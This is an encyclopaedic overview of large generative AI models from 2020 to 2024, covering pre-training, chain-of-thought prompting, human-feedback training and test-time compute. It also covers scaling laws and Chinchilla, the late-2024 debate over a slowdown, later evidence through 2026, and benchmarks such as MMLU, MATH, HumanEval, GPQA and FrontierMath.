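# AI progress from 2020 to 2024 and what experts expected next

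## Large generative models and their main releases, 2020 to 2024

A large generative model is a neural network trained on large amounts of data to produce text, code, images, sound or video. Models that produce text are called language models, and ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. Between 2020 and 2024, large generative models went from writing passable paragraphs to solving competition problems in mathematics and programming. Most of the releases came from the American companies OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Over the same years, researchers, professional forecasters, company leaders and sceptics published predictions about what would come next and when.

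### Pre-training

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. It computes a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose the training text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model, given the first five words, assigns "Paris" a probability of 0.6. The training program calculates a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is 0.51 here and would have been 0.11 at a probability of 0.9. It then changes the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, very slightly to reduce the penalty. A large model has billions of parameters.

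Pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training, repeats this step over hundreds of billions of tokens from web pages, books and encyclopaedia articles. The text has no labels marking facts or proofs, but a network whose parameters have captured some mathematics can more easily predict the next token of a proof, and the same is true for law and French grammar. To generate text, the trained model does the same calculation repeatedly. Each time, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model.

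Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that this takes. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, worked it out for OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes its prediction, and working out the adjustments costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

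6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP

OpenAI's GPT-3 was ten times larger than any earlier model of its type. A machine doing a thousand trillion operations a second would need about ten years to train it. OpenAI took on the expense partly because earlier experiments had found that prediction error falls smoothly as models grow, a pattern called a scaling law.

### Prompts with examples and with written steps

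Before GPT-3, getting a language model to do a particular task usually meant fine-tuning it, or training it further on thousands or hundreds of thousands of examples of that task. Brown and colleagues instead wrote the task into the prompt, the text that the model continues, and left the model's parameters unchanged. For translation, the prompt might contain a few English sentences with their French versions, followed by an English sentence on its own, so that the likeliest continuation is its French translation. Given only an instruction (zero-shot), GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the general-knowledge questions in a set called TriviaQA. Its score rose to 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with a longer run of examples (few-shot), better than any fine-tuned model working without reference material. The method hardly worked on some other tasks. For example, GPT-3 did little better than guessing on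 the hardest tests of whether one sentence follows from another.

Models also struggled with arithmetic that took several steps, but they did better when the examples in the prompt showed the steps. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the prompt's example was a question about tennis balls followed only by its answer, the model wrongly answered 27. When the example included the steps, the model wrote out its own steps too (23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9). Eight such worked examples more than doubled the largest models' scores on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems.

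Writing out steps gives the model more tokens, and so more computation, before it answers. To test whether the extra computation alone explained the gain from writing out steps, Wei and colleagues had the model print a row of dots instead of the reasoning, and the gain disappeared. It also disappeared when the reasoning came after the answer, so both the content of the steps and their position mattered. Models much below 100 billion parameters wrote fluent but illogical steps and often did worse than without them.

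### Training on human feedback

A pre-trained model continues text, so it may not do what someone asks. It may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI addressed this mismatch in three steps, using 40 contractors.

1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such demonstrations.
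2. For another 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked several of the model's answers from best to worst. The researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings.
3. The language model answered 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm adjusted the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Training by trial and score in this way is reinforcement learning.

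People preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons at equal size. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3 with 175 billion, which suggests that progress shouldn't be measured by size alone. On tasks where answers should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). Most of the judges were contractors who had produced the model's training data, but a separate group who had produced none had similar preferences. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the method fits a model to the preferences of the particular people who label the data, not to human values in general.

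OpenAI (2022) trained ChatGPT with the same method as InstructGPT, applied to conversation. Trainers wrote dialogues in which they played both the user and the assistant, and then ranked alternative replies. In one example from the announcement, the models were asked about Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT replied that he was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT replied that he died in 1506. OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's wordiness partly to trainers who preferred longer answers. It also acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible nonsense, which is hard to fix through training when the reinforcement learning has no source of truth to check against.

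### Test-time compute

Developers train a model once, but the model uses more computation, called test-time compute, each time it answers a question. A model can use more test-time compute by writing out its reasoning. Developers can also put the same question to the model many times and take the most common answer, which helps because wrong answers tend to vary more than right ones. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) raised the score of Google's mathematics model Minerva on MATH, a set of competition-style school problems, from 33.6% to 50.3% by taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem.

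In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested how far extra computation at the time of answering can substitute for a bigger model. They gave problems from the MATH benchmark to a version of PaLM 2, a Google language model, and compared two methods. In one, the model revised its answer several times in a row. In the other, it produced many candidates, and a verifier (a network trained to judge solutions) chose among them. Revision helped more on easy problems, while harder ones needed fresh attempts or a search in which the verifier checked each step. By choosing the method according to difficulty, they matched the results of the ordinary approach, picking the best of many candidates, with about a quarter of the computation. They also compared the small model with one 14 times larger, keeping total computation equal. The small model often won on easy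 and middling problems, but on the hardest it gained very little from extra attempts, and the larger model was the better use of computation. They judged difficulty from 2,048 sample answers per problem and did not count the computation needed to produce them.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 was trained by reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of reasoning before it answers, to notice mistakes and to try another approach when one fails. Accuracy rose with more of this training and with more computation per answer. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, the earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems. o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when the most common answer from 64 attempts was used, and 93% when a scoring program picked from 1,000 attempts. Since then, scores have been hard to interpret without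 knowing how much computation went into each answer.

### How diffusion models make images

Most image generators of the period work by diffusion. During training, a program adds random noise to a picture until it is unrecognisable, and a neural network learns to reverse the process by estimating a slightly cleaner picture from a noisy one. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, while a numerical encoding of the user's description guides each step. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) showed that the method could produce high-quality images, but it was slow at first because the network had to process every pixel at every step. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues reported that training a leading model would take a single graphics processor 150 to 1,000 days.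 They instead compressed each picture into a much smaller grid of numbers that keeps what the eye notices, ran the diffusion on that grid, and expanded the result into a full image.

### The releases

GPT-3 appeared in May 2020. It was new in that one model could do many tasks from a few examples in the prompt. It could also write short news articles that readers had trouble telling from ones written by people.

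Two OpenAI systems extended the approach in 2021. The first DALL-E, announced in January, drew pictures from written descriptions. In *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021) turned each picture into 1,024 image tokens and trained a model to predict them after the caption, as a language model predicts words, rather than using diffusion. DALL-E could draw combinations never seen in photographs, such as a tapir made of accordion, though not reliably. Codex, which followed in July, could write short working programs from English descriptions. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that it solved 28.8% of 164 small programming problems at the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none. A descendant of Codex powered GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers as they type.

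Google's PaLM (April 2022) had 540 billion parameters. Given eight worked examples, it could solve school word problems better than a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for the purpose. Minerva (June 2022) was PaLM with further training on mathematical web pages and scientific papers. Without a calculator, it could write out solutions to competition mathematics and to nearly a third of a set of undergraduate science problems. The graders checked only the final answer, so some of the solutions they counted as correct may have contained faulty steps. DALL-E 2 (April 2022) switched to diffusion. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) reported images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, up from 256 by 256 for the first version. The system could also produce variations on an existing picture or alter it according to a written instruction. Stable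 Diffusion (August 2022) used the compressed method of Rombach and colleagues, and anyone could download it and make images on a home computer with a good graphics card.

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. Its underlying model had finished training early that year. The new ability was holding a conversation, in which ChatGPT could answer follow-up questions, admit errors and object to a false premise. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is OpenAI's latest fix for GPT-3* (2022) called it "slick" but noted that it still made things up.

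OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) accepted images as well as text and did well on professional examinations. OpenAI claimed in *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it scored in the top 10% on a simulated US bar exam. A later reanalysis, cited in *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), put it at the 68th percentile of those who sit the exam in July. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size or training compute, and outsiders have had to estimate such figures for most leading models since. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, released its assistant Claude in the same month, and by May Claude could process about 75,000 words at once, enough for a novel. In July, Meta released Llama 2, a set of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, trained on human feedback, that businesses could download, adapt and run themselves (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *Llama 2*, 2023). *A Review of Multi-Modal Large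 Language and Vision Models* (2024) records that they were weaker than GPT-4.

In February 2024 Google announced Gemini 1.5, which could work with up to a million tokens at a time, roughly an hour of video or several long books. In the same month OpenAI showed Sora, a model that made video clips of up to a minute from a description. OpenAI released Sora to the public in December, during a 12-day series of announcements, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details o3 reasoning model with record-breaking benchmark scores* (2024). Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June. A revised version in October could operate an ordinary computer by reading the screen, moving the cursor and typing. It was an early example of an agent, a model set up to act over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. On 12 September OpenAI released a preview of o1, which used the trained reasoning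 described above.

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but did not yet release it. On ARC-AGI-1, a test built around unfamiliar visual patterns, GPT-4o had scored 5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives o3's score as 75.7% at about $26 a puzzle, and 87.5% with 172 times the computation, at about $4,560 a puzzle. Paying a person to solve a puzzle cost about $5. OpenAI had trained the tested version of o3 on some of the test's public practice puzzles. Few people ever used that version, because the o3 that customers received in April 2025 was a different one.

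### Reading a forecast

Many forecasts about AI concern benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Imagine a forecaster who, in January, has to say what the best score on some benchmark will be at the end of the year. A single number would hide how sure she is. A probability distribution spreads 100% of belief over the possible results:

| Best score at the end of the year | Probability |
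|---|---|
| Below 40% | 5% |
| 40% to 55% | 20% |
| 55% to 65% | 25% |
| 65% to 75% | 25% |
| 75% to 90% | 20% |
| Above 90% | 5% |

Her median is 65%, so she thinks the result is as likely to be above that as below it. Her 90% interval runs from 40% to 90%, leaving a 5% chance on either side. If the best score turns out to be 85%, her median was too low, but the result is still inside her interval. A score of 97% would be outside it, and she would have to explain why her forecast missed.

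One result is weak evidence of whether a forecaster's probabilities deserve trust. Judging them takes many forecasts and a test of calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If she is well calibrated, about 90 out of 100 of her 90% intervals should contain the result, and about 70% of the events to which she gives a 70% chance should occur. If only 60 of the intervals contain the result, she is overconfident. Calibration alone isn't enough, because an interval from 0% to 100% always contains the result but is uninformative. Forecasts about AI are also not independent of one another. A year of unexpectedly fast progress can push the results of twenty questions above her median forecasts together, and those twenty misses are closer to one mistake than to twenty.

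Other forecasts pick a capability, often called a milestone, and assign probabilities to the dates by which it might arrive. A median of 2040 means the forecaster sees a 50% chance that the milestone arrives by the end of 2040. The same forecaster may well give it a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, and that early possibility can matter more than the median to someone deciding how to prepare. The median a survey reports for a group is the middle answer among its members, who may disagree by decades.

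By December 2026, the leading models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

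## Scaling laws, training compute and the dispute over a slowdown

Most forecasts of further AI progress are based on a pattern in pre-training. A language model's predictions improve smoothly as developers add parameters, text and computation, so small experiments can show roughly how much a far larger model will improve. Researchers measure this improvement with the loss, the pre-training penalty on each token averaged over a large body of text. A model with a loss of 2 typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%.

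### The first scaling laws

The measurements that made the regularity famous come from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Working mostly at OpenAI, they trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. When text and training time were ample, the loss L of a model with N parameters was close to

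L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

This equation is a power law, so every doubling of N cuts the loss by the same proportion, here about 5%. Doubling the amount of training text cut it by about 6%. For training compute the exponent was 0.050, so ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11%. Halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute.

Kaplan and colleagues found that a network's shape had little effect on its loss, even when they changed the ratio of its width to its depth fortyfold. A laboratory could therefore train a series of small models and extend the trend to estimate the loss of a larger one before training it. The trend showed no sign of flattening over more than six orders of magnitude, though they noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

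"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) recommended that a developer with ten times the computation make the model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only about 1.8 times as much text. Developers concentrated on making models larger. Google's DeepMind built Gopher with 280 billion parameters, and Microsoft and Nvidia built a model with 530 billion, but each was trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, about as many as GPT-3.

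### Chinchilla and the value of more text

That advice turned out to be wrong. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes at each. A model that is too small for its budget lacks capacity, and one that is too large uses up the budget before it has been trained on enough text. Comparing the best sizes across budgets showed that parameters and training text should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the computation requires about 3.2 times as much of each.

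Hoffmann and colleagues traced the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it on a schedule during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for every run and measured losses partway through, but a model halfway through a long schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule ends at that point. Kaplan and colleagues had also used many very small models, with under 100 million parameters. In a direct test at 10²¹ operations, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the optimal size under the new rule, beat one with the 4.7 billion that the old rule gave.

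Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because the next word is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from using a limited number of parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Training compute is about 6ND, the rule used to calculate the figure for GPT-3.

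To test the formula, they trained Chinchilla, a model with a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times its text. The formula gives these values for the two models:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Unavoidable loss (E) | 1.69 | 1.69 |
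| Extra loss from limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Extra loss from limited text | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Shrinking the model raises the loss by 0.03, and the extra text lowers it by 0.09. The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed compute budget between model size, N, and the amount of training text, D. If N rises by 1%, D must fall by about 1%. The larger model lowers the loss by 1% of a × A/N^a, and the missing text raises it by 1% of b × B/D^b. The division is best when these two effects are equal. For Gopher, a × A/N^a is 0.018 and b × B/D^b is 0.070, so a small increase in text would have lowered the loss about four times as much as the same percentage increase in model size.

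Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every collection that Hoffmann and colleagues tried. On MMLU, a multiple-choice examination in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%. It also needed about a quarter of the compute to run. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that Chinchilla's training data, which was four times as large, was more likely to include some of the test passages. They had also made only two training runs at that scale, which is weak evidence for extending the curves much further.

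The result became a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model of its size should be trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, using twelve times as much computation as GPT-3. But the rule minimises only the cost of training. A company that expects its model to answer billions of questions can save money overall by training a smaller one for longer. Meta trained the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens, or nearly 290 per parameter.

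### The corrected formula

The published formula had an odd feature. It favoured about 70 tokens per parameter, although the other experiments in the same paper pointed to 20 and DeepMind had trained Chinchilla at 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, set out to explain the mismatch. They worked at Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the training runs from the position and colour of the dots in one of the paper's charts, and fitted the formula again:

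L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

The new fit puts the best ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other experiments. Besiroglu and colleagues found two mistakes in the old fit. The Chinchilla paper rounded an exponent of 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the formula's text term by about 13% for a typical training set. The fitting program also stopped before it reached the best values, because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them. One of Chinchilla's lead researchers confirmed this. The same fault produced margins of error so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

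With the corrected numbers, the predicted losses are 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so Chinchilla's advantage shrinks from 0.06 to 0.03. The conclusion that size and text should grow together still holds, and other groups have reproduced it, though one found that better text lowers the best number of tokens per parameter. The outlook for further scaling changed more. The original fit put Chinchilla 0.25 above the unavoidable loss, while the new fit puts it only 0.16 above. A forecaster extending the curve to models thousands of times larger would get noticeably different answers from the two fits, even though they are based on nearly the same data.

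### Growth in compute and efficiency

To put dates on a scaling law's predictions, forecasters need to know how fast training compute grows. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. OpenAI's models fit that pace. GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released less than three years later, took about 2 × 10²⁵, an increase of a little over fourfold a year.

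Better methods also let developers reach the same loss with less computation. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.8 each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. They concluded that growth in compute had still contributed more than better methods to the improvement over the period.

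*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found in experiments that many of the savings from better algorithms depend on scale. This is a reason for caution about multiplying the two rates to conclude that "effective" compute grows about twelvefold a year. For very small training runs of about 10¹⁵ operations, all the improvements tested reduced the compute needed by only a factor of eight. At the compute levels of 2023 the savings were far larger, but 72% of them, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from the switch from LSTMs, which read text one token at a time, to the transformer, introduced in 2017. Most of the rest came from Chinchilla's better balance of model size and training text. The smooth halving every eight months may therefore be the average of a few large jumps, some of which saved so much compute only because training runs were also growing.

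Those estimates concern the prediction of text. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) measured efficiency by performance on benchmarks. They combined results from many benchmarks into one scale, so that models could be compared even if they had not been tested on the same ones, and then compared the compute used to train equally capable models from different years. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold each year, just beyond the fast end of the earlier interval.

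### From loss to abilities

People who use or regulate AI want to know which tasks a model will be able to do, but a scaling law predicts the model's loss, which is only loosely connected to those abilities. By the original formula, the step from Gopher to Chinchilla raised the probability of the correct token from about 13.6% to 14.4%, and nobody could have worked out from those figures that the MMLU score would rise by almost eight points. The loss is an average over every token in the test text, so the few tokens that decide whether a proof is valid hardly affect it.

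In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models since 2022 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The losses were measured on OpenAI's internal code, which is easier to predict than ordinary prose, so they are much lower than Chinchilla's. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4, which could make good use of written reasoning steps, had a loss of about 0.91. Models began to solve open problems in mathematics after the loss fell to about 0.76. Pachocki stressed that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which loss. Researchers call such abilities emergent. Pachocki expects more of them at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, but writes that he doesn't know what they will be.

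Forecasters can use a scaling law and a training budget to estimate next year's loss fairly well. Predicting whether a model with that loss could write a publishable proof is less reliable, and requires either judgement or a separate trend in test scores.

### The dispute of late 2024

By November 2024, GPT-4 was 20 months old and OpenAI had not released a much larger successor. On 9 November The Information reported that OpenAI's next big model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3 and was not reliably better at programming. Four days later Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. If they were right, the most expensive training runs to date were producing smaller improvements than the companies had hoped.

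Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, offered a theoretical basis for the case for a slowdown in a talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS on 13 December 2024. He argued that pre-training as the field knew it would end because computing power keeps growing while the supply of text does not. "We have but one internet," he said, comparing data to a fossil fuel. He did not predict an end to progress, and he named agents, artificially generated data and more computation when a model answers among the possible successors to pre-training.

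Chinchilla's scaling rule supports his concern, because if model size and training text grow together, a hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a run of 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations would need 216 trillion tokens, more than 150 times as many as Chinchilla was trained on. If compute grew fourfold a year from GPT-4, the largest runs would reach that size around the end of 2027. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, compared such growth with the total stock of public text written by people. In the current version of their paper, they estimate that training sets will match that stock between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers train small models for longer than Chinchilla's rule suggests. They thought progress might continue through generated data, learning from other kinds of data and more efficient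 use of text.

In August 2024, Epoch AI had published a more optimistic analysis, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* It considered four limits: electric power, chip production, the supply of data, and the delays that arise when very many chips train one model in step. Power and chips looked the most restrictive, while images, video and generated text could add to the supply of data. Epoch AI still judged that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, some 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. This was evidence against the claim that scaling would soon become physically impossible, but it could not settle whether companies would find such a run worth its price, which was the issue in the press reports.

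Other optimists pointed to a source of improvement that the scaling laws did not cover. OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning and long written reasoning to make o1 far better at mathematics than GPT-4o, and it announced o3 a week after Sutskever's talk. This kind of training needs much less new human text, because the model learns from its own attempts, but it needs tasks with answers that a program can check. In *How Does Claude 4 Think?*, a 2025 interview published by Patel, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas said that reinforcement learning in language models had "finally worked", but that this had been shown conclusively only in mathematics and competitive programming.

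At the end of 2024, it was unclear whether the new method would work on other kinds of tasks and how long it would keep improving results. Snell and colleagues had also found that test-time compute had limits on the hardest problems.

### What later evidence showed

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. The clearest comparison between it and the reasoning models became possible only in December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling laws, responded to Pachocki. In Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he set the loss of each model after pre-training beside its score on Anthropic's version of a capability index that Epoch AI maintains. The Chinese news site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, lists the figures for OpenAI's models:

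| Model | Released | Loss after pre-training | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored ten points higher, so larger pre-training runs still improved models. But o1 gained more than 15 points with no improvement in loss, and o3 gained 22. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. The reports of late 2024 correctly described disappointing returns from pre-training, but this did not mean that AI progress was about to stall.

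The lull in pre-training lasted longer than most people knew at the time. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI's published losses barely differ between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concluded that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 had come from later stages of training and from reasoning. However, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it moved to GPT-4o, which changes the average loss per token even if the model predicts the text equally well. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the small difference in losses may be partly an artefact.

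Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* found that overall progress had sped up. On Epoch's index, which gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. The individual scores in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* help explain why so many people expected a slowdown. The best score rose only from 125.8 in March 2023 to 127.3 in April 2024. By the end of 2024, o1 had raised it to 142.3. The early scores are uncertain, with an interval of 115 to 133 for GPT-4, but the impression of a slow year after GPT-4 had some basis. The acceleration began five months before the preview of o1, so reasoning models probably weren't the only cause.

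A more careful analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Three of the measures had sped up: the general index, a mathematics index, and the length of software tasks that models can complete. The best description was a straight line for ordinary models, followed by a jump to a second line for reasoning models that was two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Because the three that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers, Epoch AI cautioned that other abilities may have improved less.

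A deeper objection applies to any claim of acceleration. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI ability, unlike temperature, has no scale with equal units. If going from 140 to 150 points is not the same improvement as going from 120 to 130, then "twice as fast" has no clear meaning. This weakens the 90% figure more than it weakens the answer to the 2024 dispute. Even without equal units, the order of the scores is enough to refute the claim that models were about to stop improving, because o3 could do things that GPT-4o could not.

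Pre-training then recovered. Pachocki's figures show OpenAI's loss falling steeply in 2026, to below 0.8, which he attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to AI doing some of the work. The finite supply of text has not yet stopped the improvement, although 2026 is only the first year of the range that Villalobos and colleagues gave. Anthropic sped up as well. The evaluation group METR examined the company's internal data and estimated that its models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

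Anyone who had forecast from compute alone would have been most surprised by how little some leading models needed. Fourfold growth a year from GPT-4 would have put the biggest training runs of 2026 above 10²⁷ operations. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had used less than 10²⁶ to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. He says better algorithms have driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Ho and colleagues had attributed the larger share to compute, but they studied text prediction from 2012 to 2023, before reinforcement learning on reasoning became important. Kaplan's figures don't show how large other companies' runs were, and he still describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it to run the experiments that lead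 to better algorithms, so a forecaster who counts only each model's final training run will miss much of the compute that companies use.

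## Scores on exams, mathematics problems and coding exercises

Developers and forecasters have relied mostly on benchmarks to judge which tasks a model can do. Many of the scores quoted between 2020 and 2024 came from five of them: MMLU for exam knowledge, MATH and FrontierMath for mathematics, HumanEval for programming and GPQA for science. A program can mark all five, which makes testing a new model quick and cheap, but they cover only tasks with short, checkable answers.

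### How the five tests work

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected its 15,908 questions from free online sources, such as practice papers for the US medical licensing exam. One easy question asks how many whole numbers there are from 25 to 100, with the options 75, 76, 22 and 23 (the answer is 76). The model is usually given up to five solved questions from the same subject first, and its answer is whichever of the letters A to D it assigns the highest probability. Random guessing would score about 25%. Crowd workers recruited online scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that specialists would score about 89.8%, based partly on the results of strong exam candidates and partly on educated guesses.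 The best models passed the specialist estimate in 2024, and MMLU is of little use for comparing the leading models of 2026.

The same group introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from American school competitions, in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021). One problem asks how many different pairs Tom can choose from six marbles, if three are yellow and look the same and the others are red, green and blue (the answer is seven). A program compares the final answer with the official one and accepts equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2. For a human baseline, six university students each spent an hour on 20 problems without a calculator. One who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18. Models reached about 95% in 2024, so MATH also no longer distinguishes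 the best models from one another.

HumanEval is the set of 164 short programming problems on which OpenAI tested Codex. OpenAI's researchers wrote the problems by hand because models train on public code, which already contained solutions to many older exercises. To solve a problem, the model's program must pass all of its automatic tests, which average 7.7 per problem. One problem asks for a function that adds up the odd numbers in even positions of a list, counting from zero, so that the list 5, 8, 7, 1 gives 12. Chen and colleagues found that Codex had a 17% chance of solving this problem in one attempt, and a 90% chance of solving an easier one that asks for a function to add 1 to every number in a list. There is no standard human score, but they compared some of the problems to simple questions in software job interviews. Top scores passed 90% in 2024, and developers now prefer larger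 tasks such as the software repairs in SWE-bench.

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) has 448 multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. In a typical chemistry question, the test-taker reads a series of reactions and picks which of four compounds results. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts in the relevant field scored 65%, while skilled people from other fields scored 34% after spending over half an hour per question with free use of the web. Most published scores are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that two experts both answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. OpenAI later recruited its own experts, who scored just under 70% on Diamond. *Sanity Checks* still describes it as useful for comparing leading models in 2026, although the best model was missing only about 24 of the 198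 questions by the end of 2024.

Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished problems, in November 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* credits the problems to more than 60 mathematicians. One of the few public examples asks for the value at 19 of a degree-19 polynomial that meets certain geometric conditions. The answer has 25 digits, so it is practically impossible to guess, and a program can check it. At a competition that Epoch AI held in 2025, teams of four or five strong students and specialists answered about 19% of a sample of the questions in four and a half hours.

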